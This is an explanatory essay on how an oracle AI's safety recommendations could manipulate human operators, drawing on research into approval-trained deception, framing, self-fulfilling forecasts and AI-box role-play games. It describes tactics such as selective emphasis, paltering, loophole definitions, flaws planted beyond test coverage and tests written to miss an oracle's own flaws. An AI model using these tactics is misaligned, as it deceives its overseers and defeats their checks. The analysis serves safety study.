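# Manipulation of human operators through an oracle's technical safety recommendations

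## What an oracle is and how its text can mislead a reader

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the web forum LessWrong. The design is attractive because a system that can only answer questions has fewer ways to do harm than one that can also act. Researchers still pursue it. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, for example, Heitzig (2026) ties his work to the "Scientist AI" programme, which aims to build systems that predict and explain without pursuing goals in the world.

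One proposed use for an oracle is to help make other AI systems safe. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) argues that because an oracle can influence the world only through its user, researchers could consult it on the technical and conceptual problems of building more independent systems. The oracle's answer would be a safety recommendation, meaning technical advice on making AI safe, such as a theory, a design or a test of a design. An operator is anybody who questions the oracle, reads its answers or decides whether to act on them. Operators include the engineer who works through the proofs and the manager who reads a one-page summary and approves the budget.

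Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly confined AI can still affect the world through its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already listed readers' psychological weaknesses among the dangers in a 2012 paper on controlling oracles. A safety recommendation makes the problem worse than a stock forecast would, because it may run to many pages and we can more or less assume that the people who need it could not have written it.

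### Error, persuasion and manipulation

A recommendation can mislead readers through honest error, when it gives the oracle's best estimate and that estimate is wrong. Persuasion and manipulation are different from error. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), describes rational persuasion as influence that succeeds only if the evidence withstands the reader's scrutiny, and manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens the reader's capacity to reason.

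As a working definition, written advice is manipulative if it changes what a reader believes or does by means that would fail if the reader understood them. Suppose an oracle proposes a new training method that rests on a doubtful assumption. If it states the assumption on the first page and argues for it, an operator who knows why it did so can still accept the argument. If it puts the assumption in an appendix because readers skim appendices, the effect disappears once the operator learns why it is there.

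Philosophers do not agree that this definition covers everything people call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a similar account by Alan Strudler, in which manipulation is influence that works only because its target is unaware of it. The entry also gives the standard objection to such accounts, which is that most people consider nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative even though the targets know what is happening. For technical documents the narrower definition probably loses little, though it would not cover an oracle that nagged its operators by answering every question with a plea for the same design.

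Manipulation in this sense also does not require planning. A system could learn it from its rewards or from imitating human writing. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. They attribute intent only if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective.

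The difference between error and manipulation matters to operators because it affects where faults are likely to be. Errors occur wherever the system's knowledge is weak, including some places that reviewers check carefully. Faults that persist because they win acceptance will tend to be concentrated where reviewers do not look.

### Why an oracle might mislead

The oldest worry is that the oracle has a goal of its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke model an oracle that picks one output from a list to maximise its reward. They assume that at least one output would lead people to release the oracle, and that release brings the highest reward. Such an oracle gives that output whatever the question. They chose this worst case because nobody knows how capable future systems will be or how easily answers can manipulate people, and a method that works in the worst case should also work in milder ones.

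Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that oracles would have goals, as summarised on LessWrong. Correct answers are rare among possible answers, so a system that finds them must be selecting for correctness. More computing power would help it select, so an oracle could conclude that it would answer best after turning everything around it into computers. That last step does not necessarily follow. A chess program searches hard for good moves without trying to get faster hardware, because its search covers only moves. The argument is stronger for a system that compares possible answers by what readers would do after reading them. Whether an oracle does that depends on how its developers built it.

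Training for approval is a more ordinary reason that an oracle's text can mislead. Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. But people can give a poor answer a high rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested this in a simulated shop with 3,600 scenarios, in which an assistant advises a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. Before the tuning, Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about it and in 11.8% of cases where its information showed the feature to be missing. After tuning for customer satisfaction, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%.

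Liang and colleagues tested whether the model had simply lost track of the facts by comparing its claims with its internal estimates, which they read from the probabilities it gave to the options of a multiple-choice question. Their index of indifference to truth is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the model's estimated probability that a statement is true and its claim that the statement is true. *r* is near +1 for an honestly mistaken model, whose claims follow its estimates even when the estimates are wrong, and near −1 for a systematic liar. An index close to 1 means that claims and estimates have little to do with each other. The team concluded that training had left the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction in a setting where the customer could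 see only the price. An operator who cannot check a proof is in a rather similar position to that customer.

An oracle that has no hidden goal and doesn't seek approval can still go wrong, because its answer may change the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a company whose profit, once people have read a forecast, equals 70% of what it would have been without one plus 60% of the forecast. Without a forecast, the company would earn 6. If the oracle forecasts 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, and the forecast is wrong because people read it. For a forecast *p* to come true, *p* must equal 4.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives 10.5. An oracle rewarded only for the accuracy of its published forecast therefore has a reason to announce 10.5, which raises the profit by 4.5 over what it would have been without a forecast.

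That example has one self-fulfilling answer. Heitzig describes a startup with several: announcing a 0.1 chance of success makes 0.1 true, announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 true, and 0.8 also holds, though precariously. The founder's question gives no basis for choosing among these numbers, so whichever one the oracle reports, it has made a decision about her future. Heitzig accepts that oracles influence people, since people consult them for that purpose, but he worries that a capable system could choose the answers that lead to outcomes that suit it. He proposes a rule, fixed in advance, that requires the oracle to report a particular set of values so that it has no choice to make.

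*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives the same kind of example for share prices, which a forecast can change by influencing buyers and sellers. Such effects can arise even if developers don't deliberately train for them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a model might learn to predict from historical data, which its predictions could not affect, and then continue to optimize for its score in a setting where its predictions can affect the outcome. A safety recommendation can also influence the outcome it predicts. If an oracle predicts that design A will succeed and design B will not, the laboratory assigns its best engineers to A and never tests B fairly.

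### What a long answer leaves to its author

Suppose operators ask an oracle how to test a new model for hidden goals and receive a forty-page answer. Their question left nearly all of the content up to the oracle.

| The author's choice | How it might look in a safety recommendation |
|---|---|
| Which facts appear | The successful trials of a method, without the abandoned one |
| Order | Benefits in the opening summary, known failures in section 9 |
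| Emphasis | Three pages on speed, one sentence on missed attacks |
| Precision | "Rarely fails" in place of a failure rate |
| Framing | "Catches 90% of attacks" or "misses one in ten" |
| Stated confidence | "This establishes" or "this suggests" |
| Options left out | A comparison of two designs when a third was available |
| The design itself | One of several workable architectures, with its own weak points |

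The first five rows follow *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), which measured how far language models use these freedoms when given a motive. Each of its 160 scenarios supplies six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, which the model must treat as true. The model writes one summary under neutral instructions and another in the role of an institution that wants, say, more people to sign up. The instructions do not tell it to mislead anyone.

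When given an institution's goal to serve, the 12 model configurations still included 98.85% of the favourable facts and 98.52% of the adverse ones. But across pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, they put the favourable fact first about 11 percentage points more often, a shift that was significant for 11 of the 12. All 12 shifted their wording toward the institution's goal; for example, a maximum cost of $8,900 could become "just $8,900". Seven also gave significantly more of their text to the favourable side.

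So a reviewer who checked each summary against the facts would have found hardly anything to correct. However, Giannouris and colleagues assigned the goal by prompt, so the result is evidence of what models do with a goal, not that an oracle has one. They also found almost no distortion in legal scenarios for most models, and formal technical writing may be closer to law than to advertising. But the experiment may also understate the risk, because a model told to summarise six facts has little opportunity to omit any. An oracle writing a forty-page design would draw on thousands of facts, and the operators would have no list of them to check the design against.

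Liang and colleagues use "paltering" for literally true statements that mislead. For example, a report on a monitoring system might contain three true statements: the monitor caught all 50 planted attacks, two laboratories have adopted it, and it adds 2% to running costs. But all 50 attacks might have been of one kind, a third laboratory might have dropped the system after a failure, and the 2% might exclude the staff who handle false alarms. The report would then be misleading even though it contains no false statement to correct. References can mislead in the same way. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, lists selective citation of real sources and accurate quotation out of context.

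Readers also use the oracle's tone of certainty to decide how carefully to check its text. In the experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people trusted answers more when the explanation sounded more certain. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. These findings are compatible, because a text can make readers more confident in good and bad answers alike without changing their ability to tell them apart.

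Unlike the problems in the other rows of the table, the one in the last row could not be fixed by better writing. An oracle could describe a design fully, fairly and plainly, and the design could still be the one among several candidates whose flaw none of the operators knows how to look for.

### Counting the free choices

Bits give a rough measure of this freedom. A bit is the amount of choice in picking one of two options, so a yes-or-no answer gives its author one bit. Suppose the forty-page document has 200 places, five to a page, where any reader would accept either of two wordings. If the choices are independent, there are 2²⁰⁰ versions of the document, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and the author has 200 bits of free choice in the wording alone. Proposals to limit oracles to short answers start from this arithmetic. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) connects it to self-fulfilling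 answers, since an oracle that is built to give the answer most likely to come true, and is free to choose the phrasing, may well choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true.

The figure measures an oracle's room for influence, not its actual influence. Most of the 2²⁰⁰ versions would leave an operator with the same opinion, and an honest oracle that always chose the clearest wording would use none of that room. But a single bit can matter enormously when the question is whether to switch a system on. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people on questions of policy, money or health. Some participants discussed the question with a model instructed to argue for one side, while a control group read static information cards. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour, so counting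 opportunities, or even attempts, does not show an operator how many of them worked.

### Why safety advice is a special case

Most technical advice is eventually checked in a way the adviser had no part in. If an oracle recommends a bad alloy for a bridge, the load test will probably reveal the problem, because it follows a standard that other engineers wrote. But a safety recommendation can be about the test itself, and the oracle can then influence the check.

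A laboratory might monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of deception. Suppose an oracle recommends a training method that shortens the reasoning and reduces computing costs, along with a new monitor suited to the shorter text. Each recommendation may be defensible. But if the new method hides a problem that the old monitor would have flagged, the laboratory will have retired that monitor by the time the problem exists, and the new one will not detect it. An honest error in the recommendation does the same damage here as a deliberate one, because in both cases the operators have accepted the mistake and removed the monitor that would have revealed it.

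This also weakens the usual remedy of judging an adviser by results. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a mild version of the problem, which is how to reward an oracle for choosing a promising research project when there is no other project to compare it with. They suggest funding a second project at random and comparing the two. A laboratory could do the same with safety methods, provided that it measures success with an instrument that did not come from the recommendation.

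## The proposal to ask an oracle for a theory of friendly AI

*Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, suggests AI security as a useful subject for an oracle. Ideally, the oracle would produce a simple version of friendly AI that people could check. Friendly AI is an older name for a powerful AI that does not harm people, and a friendliness theory explains how to build one. The paper also sets the condition that if the oracle recommends new precautions, operators should add them to the old ones without replacing any.

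If every existing safeguard stays in place, an oracle gains little by recommending a faulty new one, and the operators waste only the effort of installing it. But a friendliness theory is a plan for a different AI, and the safeguards around the oracle do not cover whatever the operators build from it.

The paper also gives advice on preventing social engineering, which means getting past a safeguard by influencing the people who operate it. It cites role-play experiments in which a person playing a confined AI talked others into releasing him. It recommends banning long conversations with no set purpose, keeping questions narrow, and favoring answers that people can check and whose effects they can reverse. It also recommends limiting the oracle's bandwidth (how much an answer can vary) and having many independent experts search the answers for hidden messages.

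Most of this advice suits small questions. A theory of friendly AI would be broad and long, and launching a powerful AI built on it might be irreversible. Operators could break the theory into small questions, but the oracle's choices would add up across the answers. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, considers an oracle that may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer carries about 1.6 bits, so 1,000 answers carry about 1,600 bits, eight times the 200 bits of free wording in a forty-page answer. If the oracle is honest, the truth determines most of those bits, but a dishonest oracle could use all of them to manipulate its operators.

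Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concede that throttling does not stop an oracle from manipulating people through the content of its answers. Suppose a laboratory lists twenty research directions and asks whether each is promising. An oracle could answer "undetermined" nineteen times and "yes" once, for a direction it wants the laboratory to pursue because of a flaw in it. Experts looking for hidden messages would find none, because the oracle would be steering the laboratory through the plain meaning of its answers.

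### Whether the oracle would need the theory first

Yudkowsky had objected to the idea four years earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it requires an AI with general human abilities. By analogy, Yudkowsky called an oracle "FAI-complete" if people could ask it for the code of an AI that always does the right thing and get a correct answer. Such an oracle would have to understand what the right thing is, so its builders would have to solve the problem of friendly AI before they could ask about it. In a comment below the essay, he added that "Friendly Oracle AI" would be the proper name, since the builders skip none of the theoretical work.

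A partial answer in the companion paper is that a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and Kantians would each want an autonomous AI to follow their own values, and values take a lot of detail to describe. But they could all agree that an oracle is safe if it stays in its box and answers accurately.

This answer works only for some questions. The libertarian and the communist disagree when the oracle is asked which AI to build, because they want different things from the new AI, but they can still agree on whether a given monitor has a loophole. Much of safety research consists of questions like the one about the monitor, so the objection is strongest against a request for a complete theory and rather weak against requests for parts of one.

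The concern about FAI-completeness is mainly about error. An oracle with a poor grasp of human values could recommend a disastrous design by mistake. Manipulation becomes a concern only if the oracle understands those values well and uses its answer for some other purpose.

Yudkowsky's essay raises manipulation separately. He argues that even if the box has no holes, "human beings are not secure systems", and that because other humans regularly get past their defences, a superintelligence should do so even more easily. This is a fair objection to the view that a good box is enough, and Armstrong and his colleagues accept it. But it doesn't show how much persuasion an oracle could fit into a technical answer to a narrow question. It also assumes that the oracle wants something from its readers.

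He also worried about people who use powers they could not have invented, and he compared them to politicians with nuclear weapons. Even operators who receive a correct and honest design may misuse it because they don't understand where it stops working.

By 2013 he was willing to trust some kinds of output without knowing much about their source. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript of a discussion among researchers and funders, he said that he does not care what produced a mathematical proof, unless it was a hostile superintelligence able to break out of its confinement. An oracle that may output only proofs builds on this idea. He was also willing to use a well-understood statistical learning module, such as one for vision, in a friendly AI, as long as the module made no policy decisions. He worried much more about systems that choose how to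 modify themselves, and he knew of no technique for getting a friendly AI out of an arbitrary powerful system.

### An AI that only reports

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the trouble came from picturing the oracle as a prisoner. He worked out an alternative in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and major donor to the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked on friendliness theory. The system Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed resembles Google Maps. It predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, scores the outcomes by what the user asked for, and reports the best action with its likely consequences.

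A year later, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) called such a system a tool. A tool calculates the best action, as an agent does, but summarises the calculation for a person instead of carrying out the action. Google Maps can give a driver a bad route, but it has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. Karnofsky thought that a much more capable tool might likewise misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect intentional manipulation.

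He also thought that a tool could help so much with friendliness theory that all earlier work on it would become irrelevant. Researchers could examine the tool's reasoning without fear that it was misleading them. They could also use the tool to experiment safely with any utility function (the rule an agent uses to score outcomes) before giving that function to an agent.

Tallinn was not convinced by Karnofsky's position, which he summed up as three claims: the first AI with general ability will be a tool, it will have no side effects such as manipulative answers, and nobody will use it to build another kind of AI. He put the probability that all three are true below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position but that it captured his main intuitions. Because Tallinn's estimate covers the three claims together, it doesn't measure how likely he thought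 manipulation was. Someone who thought that tools would never manipulate anyone could still arrive at 1% by doubting the other two claims.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that a tool could take over the philosophical work. He admitted that programmers could build the chess computer Deep Blue without knowing its winning moves, but they understood what kind of work it was doing. Nobody understands that about a program that solves open problems in philosophy, so operators would have no good reason to believe its answer was correct. This objection again concerns error, and it applies to a tool as much as to a confined AI.

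### Explaining a plan to someone who cannot check it

Yudkowsky's more interesting objection is to the last step, in which the tool reports its result. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the true answer is that it searched billions of possible continuations. If a system claims that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people cannot even verify for themselves that the protein will fold as the system predicts. Yudkowsky expects that after a dozen answers like these, the builders will require plans to be understandable. The system then has to choose its words by their effect on a reader.

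He adapted an example from a commenter to show how this goes wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction was accurate because the patient heard it and acted on it. Rewarding the system for good outcomes instead of accurate understanding doesn't obviously help, since it may then tell people something false that leads to what it counts as a good outcome. If the builders reward it for making the reader happy, it has a reason to recommend drugs.

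In the comments under that essay, Karnofsky proposed taking the choice of words away from the system. A program would compute a plan, and a fixed procedure with no goal would print it. Other fixed procedures would answer questions about the plan's effects. People would examine the output, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and carry out the plan by other means. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could report a plan's effects, because an "effect" means an effect that somebody cares about. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A procedure that lacks the information that she values the music would have no basis for singling out its loss, and one that lists every physical consequence would never finish.

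Karnofsky pointed out that ordinary software routinely makes complex calculations understandable. Nobody could read a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map makes its reasoning clear enough. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought that finding out why it recommended a film would be much harder.

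Both seem partly right. A fixed printing procedure would remove most of the opportunity for manipulation, because nothing in it selects words for their effect on the reader. But it works best when people already know which consequences matter, as drivers do, and a laboratory asking for a new theory of safety does not know this. The more a system adapts its explanation to its readers, the more useful the explanation becomes and the more room the system has to mislead them. Language models, which now write most such explanations, are among the more adaptive systems.

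Armstrong considered the same step in *Tools versus agents* and concluded that the ability to summarise is nearly the whole problem. A real plan for something terrible would read more like a list of errands, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, and its title would not reveal its purpose. People would depend on the summary to learn what the steps would achieve together. They also could not train the system by picking the better of several summaries, because they would not understand the plan well enough to judge which summary was accurate.

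He also argued that a tool would come to favour seductive plans even if it wanted nothing. A plan that people abandon halfway achieves nothing, so a search for effective plans will tend to find plans that people do not want to stop. A commenter objected that a tool only reports which plans score highest and does not try to bring anything about. Another commenter replied that this depends on what the score measures.

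Suppose an oracle compares two designs for a friendly AI. Design A has a 90% chance of working if the laboratory builds it, but the explanation is hard to follow, so there is only a 30% chance that the laboratory will build it. Design B has a 60% chance of working if built and a 90% chance of being built. An oracle that scores designs by what would happen if people built them ranks A first, by 90% to 60%. An oracle that scores them by what will happen after people read its answer ranks B first, because B has a 54% chance of being built and working (0.6 × 0.9), while A has a 27% chance (0.9 × 0.3). The second method also picks whichever description of a design is most likely to be accepted, so it selects for persuasion even if the oracle has no goal of deceiving anyone.

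Developers therefore have some control over this kind of manipulation, and so do the people who write the questions. An answer to "Which of these designs would be safest if we built it?" can be scored without considering how readers react to it. Their reaction arguably affects the score for "What should we do to make our models safer?", because advice makes models safer only if someone follows it. The 2012 advice to keep questions narrow seems more useful for keeping readers' reactions out of the score than for limiting bandwidth.

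Armstrong thought that people could at best spot-check a tool's summaries. The companion paper describes a way to spot-check an oracle, in which operators ask only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, and then exhaustively check, say, 1,000 of the answers. They must pick these at random after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot behave well only on the answers that will be checked. If 1% of all answers are bad, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include one. But if only one answer in 10,000 is bad, the sample has only a 10% chance of including it. A theory of friendly AI is a single answer to a question that people could not have answered themselves.

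### A theory, a design and a test

An oracle could supply at least three kinds of safety recommendation, and operators would have to judge each in a different way.

The operators can judge a theory only by reading it. Karnofsky imagined a formal argument that an AI is friendly, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people, and he still put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90% if somebody then switched the AI on. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where researchers prove that a scheme is secure and then discover a mistake in the proof or in its definition of security. A commenter under Yudkowsky's reply gave an example in which a proof treats a calculation as taking no time, but an attacker can work out the secret key by measuring how long a real computer takes.

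Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that 100 careful people would all miss something, given that human values are complicated but not infinitely so. It's a good question, and Karnofsky had already admitted he had no tight argument for his figure. But they agreed that the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove. Yudkowsky wrote that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing, and a proof cannot establish that its own definitions are right.

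Both were discussing honest human authors. If an oracle writes the theory, the definitions are also the best place for it to mislead readers. Suppose the theory defines harm as physical injury and gives a sixty-page proof that a certain AI will never cause any. Reviewers could spend months confirming that every step of the proof is valid, when their time would be better spent on the one-line definition, which leaves the AI free to deceive people or take control of their institutions.

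People can partly test a design by building a small version, giving it tasks and watching what it does. Karnofsky thought a theory lacked this kind of feedback. Yudkowsky accepted such evidence within limits. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he said that after 1,000 successful draws from a barrel whose contents don't change, he would trust the next draw. He considered a real-world run after 10,000 successes in simulation different, because it doesn't come from the same barrel. He doubted that testing alone could show even a 90% chance that a superintelligence would behave well.

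Jacob Steinhardt, another participant, was less pessimistic. He argued that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would not work well enough to be dangerous, and that any capable system must be fairly robust. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are also just what worked before, and that they break all the time. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the institute, compared the problem to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers combine statistical tests with proofs and spare hardware, though he expected testing to help less with a superintelligence. A trial therefore provides some evidence of safety, and the evidence is stronger the more closely the trial resembles the eventual use.

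A trial has a reasonable chance of exposing an honest mistake by luck, but an oracle that knows how people run trials can put a deliberate flaw where trials do not reach. The companion paper calls this a "poison pill" in otherwise brilliant technology. An example would be a design that behaves well until it runs on more computers than any laboratory uses for trials. Some trials are also dangerous, because the only realistic way to test a plan for a very powerful AI is to build one.

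A test is harder to judge than a design, although it is usually shorter. Operators learn something about a model from its passing a test only if they already trust the test. They can check the test on models with known faults, but only if someone else supplies those models and knows the faults. Without that independent knowledge, the operators can't distinguish a test that passes every model from a good test applied to safe models.

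### One oracle writing both the design and the test

A laboratory in a hurry might ask the same oracle for a design and for a way to test it. Suppose the operators initially give the design a 50% chance of being safe, and a good independent test passes 95% of safe designs and 10% of unsafe ones. After a pass, the chance that the design is safe is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%.

The oracle might also write the test. If it is honest but its design is unsafe, it probably overlooked something, and it may well overlook the same thing when it writes the test. If the test therefore passes 60% of the oracle's unsafe designs, a pass raises the chance of safety only from 50% to 61%. If the oracle planted the flaw and wrote the test to miss it, unsafe designs pass as often as safe ones, and a pass leaves the chance of safety at 50%. These figures are invented, but the results would fall in the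 same order with any others in which the oracle's test is worse at catching the oracle's own flaws.

If the oracle is honest, a failed test would still raise the chance that the design is unsafe to 89%. Operators could therefore reasonably use an oracle's test to reject designs while treating a pass as weak evidence of safety.

Trying the oracle's test on other people's faulty designs helps less than it seems to, because the test might catch 90% of the flaws that human engineers plant and hardly any of the oracle's own. The 10% in the calculation would then be wrong. A better arrangement, adapted from the random checks in the companion paper, is for the oracle to commit to a design before the laboratory draws a test at random from a collection that other people wrote. The laboratory can still run the oracle's test, but under Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's rule for precautions, the design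 would have to pass the old tests as well.

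## The AI-box role-play experiments

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned against long conversations with an oracle, partly on the evidence of a role-play game that Yudkowsky started in 2002. He kept meeting people who thought a confined AI would be harmless as long as its programmers refused to release it, and who couldn't imagine any message that would change their minds. He offered to play the AI in a text chat and to pay them if he failed to persuade them to let him out.

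### The rules

Yudkowsky wrote the rules down after playing twice. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, the only one who can release it. They chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum agreed in advance. Both players must consent before either reveals anything beyond the outcome.

The AI player may lie but may not offer real money or make real threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses it, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words is not a win. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can refuse for bad reasons or for no reason, and can drop out of character. A gatekeeper who cares only about winning could type little except "no" for two hours. Yudkowsky accepted this imbalance because he wanted to settle a dispute, which would also have been settled if the AI player had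 no chance of winning.

In a 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky wrote that people had told him they would build an AI and keep it confined until it convinced them it was friendly, and that nothing it wrote could convince them against their will. He wanted a win to show them that they were wrong about themselves. One genuine release is enough to show that such a person can give in, but it doesn't show how often a laboratory's own staff would, which the laboratory needs to know to choose its precautions.

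### The games people have reported

In July 2002, Yudkowsky announced in *AI-Box Experiments* that he had played the AI against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, and that both had released him. The full protocol didn't exist yet, and the players had agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum, though he says he followed the AI player's rules anyway.

Yudkowsky described three more games in his 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had started offering him thousands of dollars if he could play the AI and persuade them to let him out. He thought they were curious rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won once and lost twice, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

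Other people also played the game, including a LessWrong user called Tuxedage. He thought Yudkowsky's rules made it too easy for a gatekeeper to answer "k" to everything or browse the web during the game, so he banned both. He reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013). Later that month he lost two games as the AI, one of them five hours and 17,000 words long.

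pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, reported a win as the AI under Tuxedage's rules and published the transcript with the gatekeeper's consent, although the players had to reconstruct part of it from memory. More recently, Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, described giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours.

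| AI player | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | AI player pays $10 on failure | Release |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | AI player pays $20 on failure | Release |
| Yudkowsky, three later games | Three volunteers | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars on release | One release, then two refusals |
| Tuxedage, January 2013 | A volunteer | Unclear | Refusal |
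| Fjoelsvider, September 2013 | Tuxedage | None reported | Refusal |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | SoundLogic | Gatekeeper pays $20 to play and $40 on release | Release |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | Alexei | Gatekeeper pays $300 to play and $750 on release | Refusal |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | Anonymous | Gatekeeper pays $300 to play and $750 on release | Refusal |
| pinkgothic, 2015 | Tarwedge | None | Release |
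| Ra, 2024 | Datawitch | None | Release |

That makes six releases in twelve games. Tuxedage later reported his record as three wins and three losses, so he won at least one more game after these.

Gatekeepers released the AI in five of the six games with small stakes or none, but in only one of the five games where a release cost them hundreds or thousands of dollars. That one release may not be much of an exception, because the gatekeeper later wrote that he had gone in intending to be indifferent to the money. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

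The expensive games differed from the others in more than their stakes, so their results don't establish that incentives protect people from manipulation. Yudkowsky's later opponents held different views from his earlier ones, and Alexei played under a changed rule. Gatekeepers who win a free game against a friend also have little reason to report it.

### What the results are worth as evidence

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence. The players were volunteers, nearly all from one online community. For a while he played only against people who advocated confinement and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. This was reasonable for his purpose, since he wanted to change those people's minds, but these players may not resemble laboratory staff.

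RationalWiki's sceptical article *AI-box experiment* points out that Yudkowsky won against his own followers and lost to outsiders. On this reading, the record measures how persuasive his ideas are to people who already believe them. The article also criticises his page about the game for listing the two early wins and omitting the later losses. He disclosed the losses in his essay, where he says he never got around to adding the later games to the page.

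Selective reporting is a bigger problem than one outdated page. In a 2013 comment, Tuxedage wrote that gatekeepers had won nearly all of the "many many" games played by then, and that he knew of only a few wins for the AI. Several commenters on Datawitch's post said they had won easily as gatekeepers, and one of them wondered whether such wins go unreported.

Selective reporting could make a low release rate look like an even split. Suppose that people play 200 games and the AI player wins 5% of them, which gives 10 releases and 190 refusals. If players write up every release but only one refusal in 19, readers see ten of each, the same even split as in the table. The table is therefore compatible with a true release rate of 50%, but also with a rate of 5% or less.

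Secrecy makes the games harder to judge, because it prevents anyone from finding out whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would also apply to a real AI. Yudkowsky defended it on the mailing list by saying that people who read a transcript would decide that the argument wouldn't have convinced them, while people who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. This is a fair point about readers, since an AI player would presumably have chosen a different argument for them.

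Commenters have suggested that a gatekeeper might release the AI to draw attention to AI risk, or in exchange for a private bribe. One commenter under Datawitch's post proposed that a trusted outsider read the transcript and report only whether anything of the kind had happened.

Tuxedage let other people read the transcripts of two games. Alexei confirmed that the anonymous game took place and followed the rules, and another reader confirmed the same for the game with SoundLogic. These checks make it less likely that the games were invented, but they don't show whether SoundLogic's reasons for giving in would have persuaded someone guarding a dangerous machine.

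Another proposal was for third parties to question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everybody could see how firmly the gatekeeper intended to refuse. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it for his next game. It would help with doubts about the gatekeeper's commitment, though it couldn't show why the gatekeeper later abandoned that commitment.

When pinkgothic published a transcript, readers reacted much as Yudkowsky had predicted. One wrote that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did if he were worried about an unfriendly AI. But he also thought the transcript showed convincingly that somebody else would release a real confined AI. Another accepted that the game was real and still didn't believe the result. The argument continued after publication, but people now had a specific case to check against their own view of what a real operator would do.

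### What gatekeepers thought before and after

The gatekeepers' predictions are perhaps more useful than the wins and losses. All four were nearly certain they would win, and two lost. Tarwedge gave pinkgothic a 0% chance of winning and lost. Datawitch thought losing to an ordinary person was impossible and also lost. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance and won, as did an anonymous gatekeeper who gave Tuxedage less than 1%.

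The AI player was no better at predicting the outcome. Tuxedage rated his chances of winning at 90% against Alexei and 85% against the anonymous gatekeeper, and lost both games.

Alexei concluded that he had been wrong to infer that no argument could persuade him just because he had tried to think of one and failed. A reviewer who says "I would notice if the oracle were misleading me" may be making the same inference. Most objections to the games don't undermine this lesson, because it requires only that some confident people gave in, or came close, for reasons they hadn't expected.

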